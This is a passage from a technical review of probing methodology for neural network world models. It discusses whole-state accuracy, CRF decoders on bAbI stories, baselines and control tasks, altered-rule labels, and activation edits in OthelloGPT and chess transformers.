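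Li, Nye and Andreas report both figures for their beaker probes, which allows a comparison. Some systems that are not probes also allow one, because they too get a whole state right only if every separate output is right. Govind and Arandjelović (2026), in *Chess Position Recognition using Faster R-CNN*, reconstruct chess positions from computer-generated pictures of a board and compare their system with an earlier one, Chesscog. Walker and Lyons (2026), in *Chess-World-Model*, trained networks to output the full chess position after every move. Each position has 75 labels, 64 for the squares and 11 for the player to move, castling rights, en passant and the move counters.

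| System | Variables | Each variable right | Whole state right, if mistakes were independent | Whole state right, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beakers, T5 | 7 | 75.5% | 14.0% | 14.3% |
| Beakers, BART | 7 | 75.0% | 13.3% | 7.6% |
| Beakers, "nothing has changed" | 7 | 62.7% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Chess pictures, Govind and Arandjelović | 64 | 99.57% | 76% | 77% |
| Chess pictures, Chesscog | 64 | 99.77% | 86% | 94% |
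| Chess moves, one-layer transformer | 75 | 95.83% | 4% | 27% |

Mistakes cluster in the last two rows. Chesscog first locates the board in the picture and then classifies the squares, so if it mislocates one board, it misclassifies many of that board's squares without affecting other boards. The transformer's mistakes probably cluster because positions early in a game are much easier than later ones.

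The "nothing has changed" baseline does the opposite. Nearly every beaker text contains an instruction that changes something, so the baseline almost always gets at least one beaker wrong, and its mistakes are spread over all the texts. BART's probe has a milder version of this problem. With an average of 4.4 unchanged beakers per text, each read correctly 86.7% of the time, and 2.6 changed ones, at 55.4%, independent mistakes would give

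$$0.867^{4.4} \times 0.554^{2.6} \approx 0.11$$

which accounts for part of the gap between 13.3% and 7.6%. On texts with artificial instructions, BART's probe again fell short of its prediction, with 88.2% of beakers and 35.9% of whole states right, against a predicted 42%. T5's close match does not show that its mistakes are independent, since clustering and spreading can cancel out.

Othello probes may do somewhat better than the 53% estimate. A probe that misses the flips along one line will misread several squares of the same board, so the same total number of errors affects fewer boards.

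### Two scores that can disagree

Accuracy on individual labels and accuracy on whole positions can rank systems differently. Walker and Lyons tested their networks on games of random legal moves. Among the smallest networks, a recurrent one called SLiCE got 92.2% of labels and 4.1% of whole positions right, while another, Gated DeltaNet, got fewer labels right (90.4%) but more positions (5.1%). Among larger versions of the two, SLiCE got more positions right (71% against 57%), but Gated DeltaNet tracked more games without a mistake (4.5% against 2.5%).

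Researchers who build dialogue systems have long faced the same choice between scoring each item and scoring the whole state. These systems keep a list of what a customer wants, such as a restaurant's area and price range, and update it at every turn. *Do you follow me?* (2022), a survey, notes that per-item accuracy tends to overstate performance, because most items do not come up in a given turn. Whole-state accuracy can understate it, because one wrong item makes the state wrong for the rest of the conversation. *Mismatch between Multi-turn Dialogue and its Evaluation Metric in Dialogue State Tracking* (2022) examined 642 dialogues that ended in a wrong state. In most of them the first error came near the beginning, so every later turn counted as wrong, even if the system handled that turn correctly.

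A probing paper should report whole-state accuracy as well as accuracy per variable. Accuracy per variable measures how much information the probe recovers, but anyone who wants to rely on the decoded state also needs to know how often all the readings are correct together.

### Ruling out impossible states

Some wrong states break a rule, and a decoder can use the rule to correct them. Govind and Arandjelović's detector may propose both a king and a queen for the same piece. Their system keeps such alternatives at first, then applies limits from the rules of chess: one king and eight pawns for each colour and, if no pawn has been promoted, one queen and two each of rooks, bishops and knights. When there are too many candidates for a kind of piece, it keeps those with the highest confidence. If the detector is more confident in a wrong candidate than in the right one, the system deletes the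 right one.

An Othello probe could use a similar rule. After $n$ moves the board holds $n + 4$ discs, so a decoder could mark the $n + 4$ squares with the lowest scores for "empty" as occupied. But the total doesn't determine who owns each disc. Ownership depends on the order of the moves, which a rule about a single board cannot use.

### Linking readings over time

A conditional random field (CRF) can connect readings from different moments. It is a classifier that scores a whole set of labels together instead of choosing each one separately. *An Introduction to Conditional Random Fields* (2010), a tutorial, uses the example of labelling names in text. "New York" is a location, but in "New York Times" the same words are part of an organisation's name, so the label for one word depends on the labels of its neighbours. In a linear chain, the simplest kind of CRF, each label is linked to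 the one before it.

Liu used such chains to decode bAbI stories. Each story involves four people, three objects and six rooms, and a simulator labels three families of variables after every sentence:

- the location of each person, which is one of the six rooms or "unknown"
- the holder of each object, which is one of the four people or "nobody"
- the location of each object, again a room or "unknown"

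The activations came from the punctuation mark that ends each sentence, at layer 14 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with about 7 billion parameters. Liu trained the decoders on 2,800 stories and tested them on another 1,200. The stories come from two bAbI tasks and average 22 sentences in one task and 74 in the other.

Take one variable, such as Mary's location, and let $v_1, \dots, v_T$ be a possible history of its values over a story of $T$ sentences. The chain gives that history the score

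$$\text{score}(v) = \text{start}(v_1) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(v_t) + \sum_{t=2}^{T} A(v_{t-1}, v_t) + \sum_{t=2}^{T} B_t(v_{t-1}, v_t)$$

The first term is a learned score for the starting value. The second adds up the separate readings $r_t$. Each $r_t$ is the output of an ordinary probe on the activation for sentence $t$, and in most of Liu's experiments this probe is an MLP with one hidden layer. The last two terms score each step from one value to the next. The table $A$ is the same for every sentence, while the probe computes a new table $B_t$ from each sentence's activation. A chain with only $A$ is static, and one that also has $B_t$ is event-conditioned.

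The decoder turns the score into a probability by taking its exponential and dividing by the sum of the exponentials for all possible histories. A location with seven possible values has about $4 \times 10^{18}$ histories over 22 sentences. The Viterbi algorithm avoids listing them all by keeping only the best history that leads to each value at each sentence, which takes 7 × 7 = 49 comparisons per sentence.

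### A four-sentence story

Suppose the story is:

1. Mary went to the kitchen.
2. Mary picked up the milk.
3. Mary went to the garden.
4. Mary put down the milk.

Suppose there are only two rooms, and the probe gives a room 3 points if the sentence names it and 0 otherwise. Without a chain, both rooms get 0 points at sentences 2 and 4, so the decoder has no basis for choosing which room Mary is in.

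Now add a static chain that gives 2 points whenever Mary stays where she was and none when she moves. For the event-conditioned chain, suppose $B_t$ adds 2 points for a move to the garden at sentence 3, where Mary "went" there, and subtracts 2 for any move at sentence 2 or 4.

| Mary's location after sentences 1 to 4 | Readings | Staying | Static total | Event-conditioned total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
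| Kitchen, kitchen, garden, garden | 6 | 4 | 10 | 12 |
| Kitchen, garden, garden, garden | 6 | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Kitchen throughout | 3 | 6 | 9 | 9 |

The static chain fills the gaps but leaves a tie between moving at sentence 2 and moving at sentence 3. Raising the reward for staying to 4 points makes the result worse, because "kitchen throughout" then scores 15 and the true history only 14. The event-conditioned chain picks the true history because it rewards a move only at a sentence that describes one.

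A second chain does the same for the milk's holder. A fixed rule then works out where each object is. Writing $P_{p,t}$ for the location of person $p$, $H_{o,t}$ for the holder of object $o$ and $O_{o,t}$ for the object's location after sentence $t$,

$$O_{o,t} = \begin{cases} P_{H_{o,t},\,t} & \text{if someone holds the object} \\ O_{o,t-1} & \text{if nobody does} \end{cases}$$

A held object is where its holder is, and an object that nobody holds stays where it was. Every object starts out as "unknown".

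| After sentence | Mary | Holder of the milk | Milk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | kitchen | nobody | unknown |
| 2 | kitchen | Mary | kitchen |
| 3 | garden | Mary | garden |
| 4 | garden | nobody | garden |

If a fifth sentence sends Mary to the office, the milk stays in the garden. Given the correct people and holders as input, the rule reproduces all 168,648 object locations in the test stories. It also keeps Daniel and the apple he is carrying in the same room, because a carried object has no separate reading that could differ from its holder's.

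### What the chain and the rule add

Liu compared decoders that directly predict object locations with composed decoders, which predict people and holders and then apply the rule. A story counts as fully right if the decoder locates all three objects correctly after every sentence.

| Decoder | Object locations right | Stories fully right |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, linear probe | 42.0% | 0.0% |
| Direct, MLP with event-conditioned chain | 51.5% | 1.7% |
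| Composed, MLP without a chain | 46.2% | 0.1% |
| Composed, MLP with static chain | 67.4% | 3.5% |
| Composed, MLP with event-conditioned chain | 98.1% | 82.8% |

For the MLP, neither the rule nor the chain is enough alone. The three composed versions use the same labels and rule and have nearly the same number of weights, so the rise from 46.2% to 98.1% is good evidence that the chain matters, especially its event-conditioned part.

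The comparison between direct and composed decoders is much less controlled. A composed decoder learns from seven labels per sentence (four people and three holders), while a direct one learns from three. With the event-conditioned chain, the composed MLP has 3.83 million weights and the direct one has 1.92 million. The composed decoder is also given the rule, whereas the direct one has to learn the rule's effects from examples. Liu acknowledges all three differences. Training a direct decoder on the person and holder labels as well, without giving it the rule, would help separate their effects.

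Most of the best MLP decoder's mistakes occur in a few stories. An average test story has about 47 sentences and therefore about 140 object locations. If mistakes were independent at 98.1% accuracy, the decoder would get every location right in only about 7% of stories of that length, but it does so in 82.8% of all stories. The mistakes cluster because, when the decoder misses a pickup, it can keep placing the object in the wrong room for many sentences.

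These decoders see the whole story before they answer, so a later sentence can correct an earlier reading. Liu also tested a version that uses only the sentences so far. It keeps probabilities instead of committing to one history. For a given object, the probability $q_t(\ell)$ of being in room $\ell$ after sentence $t$ is

$$q_t(\ell) = n_t\,q_{t-1}(\ell) + \sum_{i} c_{i,t}\,m_{i,t}(\ell)$$

where $n_t$ is the probability that nobody holds the object, $c_{i,t}$ the probability that person $i$ is carrying it, and $m_{i,t}(\ell)$ the probability that person $i$ is in room $\ell$.

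Suppose that after sentence 3 the decoder gives a 90% probability that Mary holds the milk and 10% that nobody does. It puts Mary in the garden with 95% probability and in the kitchen with 5%, and it previously put the milk in the kitchen with certainty. The milk is then in the garden with probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 and in the kitchen with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145. The formula multiplies these probabilities as if they were independent, so it loses any correlation between who holds the milk and where that person is. This version still located 97.3% of objects, so the loss hardly matters in these stories.

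Liu also trained two composed decoders on fewer stories. One was the MLP with its event-conditioned chain. The other was a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that processes the activations of all the sentences forwards and backwards before scoring any of them, so it doesn't need a chain.

| Training stories | MLP with event-conditioned chain | Bidirectional LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| 280 | 81.5% | 89.4% |
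| 700 | 93.0% | 98.2% |
| 1,400 | 96.8% | 99.4% |
| 2,800 | 98.1% | 99.6% |

Even 280 stories contain roughly 13,600 sentences with seven labels each, and bAbI uses only a few kinds of sentence. The decoder mainly has to learn how each kind affects a person or a holder, so it is not surprising that it can learn much of this from a tenth of the stories. What it learns also carries over to longer stories. A bidirectional LSTM with an event-conditioned chain, trained only on the task with shorter stories, located 97.3% of objects in the task with longer ones.

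### Is the network tracking the state, or the decoder?

Liu's control shows that the 98.1% is no evidence that Qwen keeps a nearly perfect record of where everything is. The control replaced the activations with the current sentence's input embeddings, the token vectors from before the first layer. The same decoder located 98.5% of the objects from these embeddings, even though they contain nothing from earlier sentences.

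The decoder can therefore do all the tracking itself. It only has to extract from each sentence that Mary went to the garden or that she picked up the milk, and the chains and the rule combine these readings into a consistent state. This would also explain why the size of the language model made no clear difference. The decoder was 98.0% accurate on a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and 98.1% accurate on the one with 7 billion.

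*Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* (2023) proposes that a probe should do badly on embeddings without context and well on activations that have it. This decoder fails that standard. Liu reports no control with a randomly weighted network, but the result with embeddings shows that the decoder does not need the network's layers. The full BART decoder that Li, Nye and Andreas trained on the beaker texts did depend on the network, since it recovered no whole states from a randomly weighted encoder.

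Researchers who study grammar have faced the same difficulty. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) observes that a probe for sentence structure differs from a parser, a program built to analyse sentences, mainly in what the researcher wants from it. This is why researchers usually keep such probes small. Othello is an extreme case, because the program that replays the moves to label the squares could itself serve as a decoder. Given the moves and the rules, it would get every board right, but we would learn nothing about OthelloGPT from its accuracy. Each rule added to a decoder makes it more like that program.

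Liu's weaker decoders are more informative about the network because they have less ability to track the state themselves. Without a chain, the MLP found people's locations 50.9% of the time and objects' holders 74.6% of the time. Consider a reader who sees only the current sentence, gets the location of the person it mentions right, and guesses among six rooms for the other three people. That reader would be right about

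$$\frac{1}{4} + \frac{3}{4} \times \frac{1}{6} \approx 38\%$$

of the time. The higher score suggests that the activations hold some information from earlier sentences. But "unknown" is an easy answer early in a story, which also raises the score. Running the MLP without a chain on the input embeddings would settle the matter, but Liu reports the embedding control only for the full decoder.

The direct chain's failure may be the most informative result about Qwen. "Mary went to the garden" should move the milk only if Mary is holding it. The milk's chain contains its previous location but not its holder, so it must use the activation to determine whether the milk moved. If the milk's new location were easy to read from the activation at the end of the sentence, the direct chain should have done well, but it was right only 51.5% of the time. Layer 14 apparently does not hold an up-to-date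 location for every object at that position, at least in a form that a small MLP can extract. This fits the evidence from Tang and colleagues that language models work out the contents of a box when a question requires them.

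## How much of a probe's accuracy could come from the input alone?

The moves of an Othello game determine the board. OthelloGPT's activations therefore can't contain any information about the board that isn't in the moves, and a powerful enough probe could compute the board on its own, as Liu's decoders did with the bAbI stories.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) makes this argument formally for language models. It uses mutual information, which measures how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Processing a variable can never increase its mutual information with anything else. A network's activations are a processed version of its input, so they hold at most as much information about a word's part of speech as the sentence does, and exactly as much if no two sentences produce the same activations.

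If every move list leads to a different activation, even a network with random weights contains the whole board, in the sense that the board can be computed from the activation. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, and that there is no difference between reading a property and learning to compute it.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, reply that probing should measure what a fixed kind of probe, such as a linear one, can extract, rather than mutual information. An encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the readable version, but it is useless without the key. On this view, probing measures how easily a state can be read, and a probe's accuracy means little without a comparison.

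### Untrained networks at 35% and 75%

The simplest comparison is the majority guess, which always gives the most common answer. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) rescales accuracy so that the majority guess scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{majority}}{1 - \text{majority}}$$

This corrects for uneven frequencies but little else. An Othello probe that detects only whether a square is occupied, and not the colour of the piece, gets 73% accuracy. With 47% of squares empty, that is still a recovery of about 0.49.

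A network with random weights is a stricter comparison than random guessing because its activations retain traces of the input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that a probe may beat random guessing only because of structure in the input, but that beating a random network of the same design reveals structure added by training. In a test of predicting where places are located, probes on the layers of a small trained language model did only slightly better than probes on random networks, although the difference was highly significant (Z score of about 25).

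Nanda and colleagues report that probes on random networks score about 35% for Othello, while Karvonen reports about 75% for chess. This is puzzling because guessing at random would score higher on Othello (33%, with three possible values per square) than on chess (8%, with Karvonen's 13).

The probe's 75% accuracy on the random 8-layer chess network is high mainly because so many squares are blank. Its F1 score on that network is 0.82 for blank squares, well above its score for any piece. Averaged equally over the 13 values a square can take, F1 is 0.60 on the random network and 0.99 on the trained one. That gap is wider than the gap in accuracy, which rises from 75% to 99.1%.

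The Othello figure is lower than a constant answer of "empty" would score, possibly because it uses a different metric. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates for the three values, so a constant answer scores (1 + 0 + 0)/3, or 33%. But the 75% for linear absolute probes in the same table looks like ordinary accuracy, since a probe that read only occupancy would score just 67% on the balanced measure. Traces of the moves should also lift a random network's score well above 33%, as they did for Li and colleagues.

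The probe may have failed to learn. If its answers are unrelated to the board and spread evenly over three values, it will be right a third of the time, whatever the squares hold. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* reports 33% accuracy after deleting a probe's directions, which may have a similar cause.

### Arbitrary labels

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests how well probes can learn meaningless labels. The control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, and the word keeps that tag in every sentence. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on real tags minus the accuracy on random ones. The table shows the results for the first layer of ELMo, an early language model.

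| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe is barely more accurate on the real task but can memorise far more. Selectivity can also distinguish networks with similar accuracy. Linear probes scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer, with a selectivity of 31.4, and 96.3% on an untrained network, with a selectivity of only 20.6. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words.

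The control score also depends on the model being probed. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the probes read a model with random weights. Random labels pose another problem for world states because they follow no rule, so they test whether a probe can memorise but not whether it can compute. A probe that worked out Othello's flips from the moves would fail on random labels and therefore look selective.

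Control labels are more useful when they target a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predicts success from activations at different positions in a chain of reasoning. Success is more common at some positions than at others, so a probe could do well just by detecting the position. One control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. All 50 probes in the main comparison beat this control. An equivalent control for Othello would shuffle the labels for square D5 among boards with the same move number. A probe trained on those labels could still learn how often D5 is empty at move 20, but not what D5 contains in a particular game.

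### What the network adds to a baseline

Subtracting a baseline's accuracy from a probe's can hide what a network contributes. For example, a baseline that records who placed each disc gets about 80% of squares right. A hypothetical network might store only the current owner of every disc that has changed hands. A probe on that network would get only about 65% of squares right, even if it answered "empty" wherever it had no information. The probe scores 15 points below the baseline, even though the network stores the changes of ownership that the baseline lacks.

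Conditional probing, the method of Hewitt and colleagues, trains one probe on the baseline $B$ and the activation $h$ together, and another on the baseline with zeros in place of the activation:

$$\text{gain} = \text{accuracy}(B, h) - \text{accuracy}(B, 0)$$

In the example, the gain is about 20 points. Hewitt and colleagues used the method on RoBERTa, a language model whose later layers seemed to lose information about parts of speech. They used the input embeddings as the baseline and found that most of the lost information was already in the embeddings. The information that the network derived from context persisted into much deeper layers.

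### Floor, ceiling and headroom

A baseline can also use the input directly, without any network. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence only if it beats both the majority guess and a classifier that sees only the text of the question. Garg turns such comparisons into a scale. The floor is the score that a decoder can reach from a chosen set of simple input features, and the ceiling is the best score possible from the full input. The difference between them is the headroom, and a probe's normalised score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

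$$U = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

The ceiling matters when the input leaves part of the state uncertain. Garg trained transformers to combine the results of several studies whose true effects vary by a hidden amount. When the data became noisier, a probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered 0.78 of the range between floor and ceiling before the change and 0.82 after it. The network therefore extracted about the same share of the available information, even though the noisier data contained less.

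In Othello, the ceiling is exactly 1. For the floor, Garg used three sets of features, each including the one before. The first contains only the move number and the square. The second adds whether either player used the square in the last four moves, and the square's distance from the latest move. The third adds which player placed a disc there and how long ago, without simulating any flips.

| Floor features | Floor accuracy | $U$, linear absolute | $U$, nonlinear absolute | $U$, linear relative |
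|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move number and square | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Recent moves added | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Who placed each disc added | 0.80 (0.81 for relative labels) | −0.30 | 0.45 | 0.92 |

Garg's linear probe on absolute labels scored 0.74, so with the third floor

$$U = \frac{0.74 - 0.80}{1 - 0.80} = -0.30$$

The linear absolute probe beats the majority guess and both weaker floors, but the third floor is the right comparison for whether the network represents the effects of flips, and by that standard the probe provides no evidence that it does. With player-relative labels, a linear probe on the same network recovers 92% of the headroom, so the recoding lets it read most of the effects of flips. A negative $U$ therefore does not show that a network lacks the information.

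The value is negative partly because Garg compared a linear probe with gradient-boosted decision trees, which are nonlinear and scored 0.80. A linear decoder on the same features scored 0.76, which would give a $U$ of about −0.06. The features record who placed a disc relative to the player to move, so a linear decoder has the same difficulty recovering black and white as a linear probe does.

The 45% for the nonlinear probe may be too low. Garg trained on about 4,700 positions per square, far fewer than the original studies, and describes the resulting $U$ values as lower bounds. Li and colleagues' best nonlinear probe was 98.3% accurate on absolute labels, which would recover about 92% of the headroom above the same floor. The gap between 45% and 92% seems to reflect how much easier the relative code is to learn from few examples. With enough examples, both kinds of probe can recover most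 of the board.

Richer features, such as a rule of thumb that approximates flips, would raise the floor further. If the features included a full replay of the game, the floor would be 1, leaving no headroom to measure. The features should leave out exactly the computation the researcher wants to find in the network, and Garg recommends choosing them before looking at any probe scores.

The same calculation helps with text. For the T5 beaker probe, assuming that nothing has changed gives a floor of 62.7%. The probe scored 75.5%, which closes about a third of the gap between that floor and 100%. Liu's decoder scored slightly lower on activations than on input embeddings, which puts it below the floor set by the input alone. Garg also examined published probes that read a user's age, gender, education and social status from a chatbot's activations. Those probes scored 94% to 98%, but a classifier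 that saw only the wording of the conversations scored 92% to 98%.

### Labels from a world with different rules

A floor shows what simple features can predict, but a probe with hidden layers might still compute the rest itself from the activations. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, test for this by changing the rules that produce the labels. They trained a 350-million-parameter language model on short programs that steer a robot around an 8 × 8 grid. Each training text contains the program and the grids before and after it, but never the grids in between. They trained probes to read the robot's position, its direction and whether it faces a rock after each command.

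The rules of this world affect a probe's accuracy in three ways. They shape the text that trains the language model, the labels that train the probe and the labels that test it. Only the first concerns what the language model has learned. Let $\text{acc}(A, B)$ be the accuracy of a probe that is trained and tested on states under rules $B$, using a language model trained on text from a world with rules $A$. If $M$ stands for the real rules and $M'$ for altered ones, the language model's contribution is

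$$\text{acc}(M, M) - \text{acc}(M', M)$$

Measuring this directly would mean training a second language model under the altered rules. Jin and Rinard instead keep the original model and train a second probe, whose labels are the states that the same programs would produce under the altered rules. This works if $\text{acc}(M, M')$ is at least as high as $\text{acc}(M', M)$, because then

$$\text{acc}(M, M) - \text{acc}(M', M) \;\geq\; \text{acc}(M, M) - \text{acc}(M, M')$$

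If the right-hand side is positive, the language model's contribution must be positive too. The additional requirement that $\text{acc}(M', M')$ be at least $\text{acc}(M, M)$ guarantees the same result with the two worlds exchanged.

In the main experiment, the altered rules make "turn right" a left turn, "turn left" a step forward and "move" a right turn. The command names are arbitrary tokens, so the two sets of rules are equally hard to learn. A probe that only computed the states from the commands should be equally accurate under both. By the end of training, linear probes and probes with one or two hidden layers were all more accurate under the real rules.

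Higher accuracy did not always mean a larger advantage over the altered rules. Training programs could end only after certain numbers of commands, so the language model had seen final grids only for programs of those lengths. On intermediate states reached after one of those numbers of commands, the probe with two hidden layers scored about 51%, 15 points more than under the altered rules. On the other intermediate states it scored about 58%, but this was weaker evidence that the language model had learned the states, because the advantage was only 7 points.

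The measured difference depends on which altered rules are used. When Jin and Rinard swapped only left and right turns, the difference was close to zero, because the robot usually followed a mirror image of its original path and the labels hardly changed. They therefore do not treat a null result as evidence against learning, and they accept a positive result from any valid set of rules. It is then important to choose the rules in advance, because a researcher who tries many sets may find a positive difference by chance. Some properties, such as "dog" being a noun, have no plausible alternative.

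For Othello, a researcher could label boards as if each move flipped only the two outermost discs of a line, then train a second probe on the same activations to predict those labels. These boards should be easier to predict from disc placement because they involve fewer flips, so if the probe trained on the real boards were more accurate, it would be hard to attribute the difference to the probe. The researcher would still need to check that the conditions hold.

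### What to report

A report on a factored probe should include:

- the accuracy for each variable and for the whole state, with F1 scores or balanced accuracy where some values are rare
- the majority guess for each variable at each step, since a single guess for the whole board is too easy to beat
- the score of the same kind of probe on a random network, with a check that the probe has at least learned the most common answer
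- one or more floors from the input, with the features and decoders that produced them, and the ceiling if the input does not fully determine the state
- the size of the probe and the number of training examples, which should be the same for the floor as for the probe
- for probes with hidden layers, a comparison with labels from altered rules, wherever a simulator can produce them.

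## Does the network use the state that probes read?

A probe can read a variable that the network does not need. *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (Baldwin, 2024) generated Othello games whose moves favoured one corner of the board and trained probes to identify that corner. The probes were up to 93% accurate, against 25% for guessing, even when they read a network trained only on random games with no favoured corner. Training on random games did not require the network to represent the preference, but its activations contain the board, and the preference can be inferred from a board with many discs near one corner.

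The residual stream can easily carry information that the network doesn't use, because each layer adds to the vector without clearing it first. Suppose an activation has two numbers and the network's output depends only on the first. A probe can read the second perfectly, even though changing it would not affect the output. Testing whether the network uses the information a probe reads therefore requires changing the activation.

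### How to edit a board

In an editing experiment, researchers take an unfinished game, choose a square and a new value for it, and use an ordinary program to list the legal moves on the edited board. They then run the network on the original moves, alter its activations partway through so that the probe reads the new value, and run the remaining layers. If the network uses the board state that the probe reads to predict moves, its predictions should fit the edited board even though its input has not changed.

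Li and colleagues introduced the usual score in 2022. If the edited board has $N$ legal moves, they take the network's $N$ most probable moves and count the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves left out. Each illegal move takes the place of a legal one, so it counts as two errors. For example, a network that gets seven of eight legal moves right makes two errors. An average of 0.10 errors therefore means about one wrong move per 20 test positions.

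The original edits used gradient descent. Training a probe adjusts its weights to lower its loss, but here the probe stays fixed and the activation $x$ changes instead:

$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial L(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

$L$ is the cross-entropy loss between the probe's output $p(x)$ and the edited board $B'$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of each step. With a nonlinear probe, the best direction depends on the current activation, so it has to be recalculated at every step and for every position.

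Nanda and colleagues replaced all this with one addition. To turn a disc from "yours" to "mine", they add the probe's "mine" direction for that square, multiplied by a fixed strength. To erase a disc, they add the "empty" direction. The two methods are closely related, because for a linear probe the gradient step works out as

$$x' = x + \alpha \sum_c (y_c - p_c)\,w_c$$

where $y_c$ is 1 for the new value and 0 for the others, and $p_c$ is the probability that the probe gives to value $c$. If the probe starts out sure that the disc is yours, the first step adds the "mine" direction and subtracts the "yours" direction.

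| Average errors | No edit | Gradient descent, nonlinear probe | Vector addition, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The simpler method, which uses the same vector in every game, does at least as well as gradient descent. It is also better evidence that the network uses the state that probes read, because gradient descent can tailor a change to each activation.

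Memory of similar games cannot explain these results, because no legal game removes a disc, so boards with erased discs never appeared in training. Li and colleagues also tested 1,000 edited boards that legal play cannot reach. The network averaged 0.06 errors with the edits and 2.59 without them.

They used the same edits to find out which squares a prediction depends on. They changed each square in turn and recorded how far the probability of the top move fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as expected of a network that predicts good moves.

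### Why one layer is often too few

A probe can read the board from one layer, but edits usually have to cover several. The 2022 edits worked best when they changed five consecutive layers, starting in the middle of the network. In one example, Li and colleagues flipped the disc on C4, and the next layer flipped it back. The change lasted only after they repeated the edit in later layers.

Nanda and colleagues suggest two reasons: later layers may use information that earlier layers left in the residual stream, and networks sometimes repair their own calculations after a disturbance. In their 2025 paper on world models, Li and colleagues add that the network builds the board over many layers while other parts of them are already using it, so a change in one place can come too late for some parts and too early for others. Editing every layer has the strongest effect on the network, though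 *MetaOthello* warns that it may overdo the change.

Baldwin got nearly perfect results in some examples on an OthelloGPT he had trained himself, by intervening on a single layer and tuning the strength. In a more drastic test, he used the pseudo-inverse of the probe's weights to calculate an activation from a board in a different game, then replaced the network's whole activation at the latest move with it. This removes everything at that position that the board probe does not read. The network still separated legal from illegal moves on the new board fairly well.

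Over roughly 28,000 such replacements, the errors were smallest after layers 4 and 5. Replacements at earlier layers mostly reverted to the true board, because attention kept bringing in information from the real moves. Those at later layers lacked calculations that the network had already started. The single-square edits show that the board directions influence the moves, and the replacements suggest that little else at that position is needed halfway through the network.

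### Removing pieces in chess

For chess, Karvonen picked the piece the network was about to move and subtracted that piece's direction for its square, such as "my pawn" on c2. He did this on 5,000 boards and sampled five moves from each. The table shows the percentage of these moves that were legal.

| Network | On the original board | With the piece removed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, no edit | 99.9 | 40.5 |
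| 16 layers, edited | 85.4 | 92.0 |
| 8 layers, no edit | 99.8 | 41.0 |
| 8 layers, edited | 81.8 | 90.4 |

The edit appears to do more than discourage the network from moving that pawn. Discouragement alone could explain the jump from about 41% to about 92%, because most moves by other pieces are legal whether the pawn is there or not. But in the 16-layer network, 6.6 percentage points more of the edited network's moves were legal with the pawn gone than with it in place (first column of numbers), so at least 6.6% of the moves were legal only with the pawn gone. These moves go onto or through the vacated square, and avoiding pawn moves would not explain them.

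Davis and colleagues ran a similar test on their 12-layer chess network, with almost 500,000 edits. They added up the probability that the network gave to all legal continuations, rather than sampling moves.

| Edit | Judged against | Probability on legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original board | 99.7% |
| None | Board without the piece | 41.0% |
| Linear probe's direction | Board without the piece | 88.8% |
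| Directions from sparse autoencoders | Board without the piece | barely above 41% |
| Activation from six tokens later | Board six tokens later | 62.0% |

All the edits used the same scaling, so the differences in their effects come from direction. Random vectors of the same length as the probe's vector left the network's top prediction unchanged 98.75% of the time, compared with 0.05% for the probe's direction. The last row is a weak comparison, because adding a later activation to the current one mixes two boards.

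The 88.8% may again partly reflect cases where the network only stopped preferring one piece. One example in the same paper is more convincing. After 1.e4 d5, the network gave 75.8% of its probability to capturing the black pawn on d5 with the white pawn on e4. The researchers edited only black's pawns, moving one from d5 back to d7 and another from e7 to e5, which leaves the white pawn on e4 blocked with nothing to capture. The network then gave almost no probability to moving that pawn and 76% to moving the pawn on d2, although the edit contained no direction for e4.

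Editing variables other than the board state, such as player skill, also changes how the network plays. Karvonen took the average activation in games between strong players and subtracted the average for weak ones to get a skill vector, then added it to the network's activations as it played the chess program Stockfish at its lowest level. From the normal starting position, this raised the 16-layer network's win rate only from 69.6% to 72.3%, but subtracting the vector cut it to 11.9%. In games that began with 20 random moves, adding a skill vector raised the win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%. A likely reason is that random openings resemble weak play, so the unedited network then predicts weak moves.

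### Edits that spill over

When Karvonen deleted the pawn on c2, the probe's readings of the other pawns became less distinct. Baldwin shows how such a side effect can cause a mistake. He flipped the disc on A1 from white to black in a position where this should not have changed the legal moves. The probe's reading of B2 also flipped to black. The network then gave a low probability to B4, which was legal on the board he intended but illegal on the board the probe now read, because of the black disc on B2.

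The cause is simple to write down. Adding $\alpha$ times the direction for one square changes the score for another by

$$\alpha\,(w_{\text{A1}} \cdot w_{\text{B2}})$$

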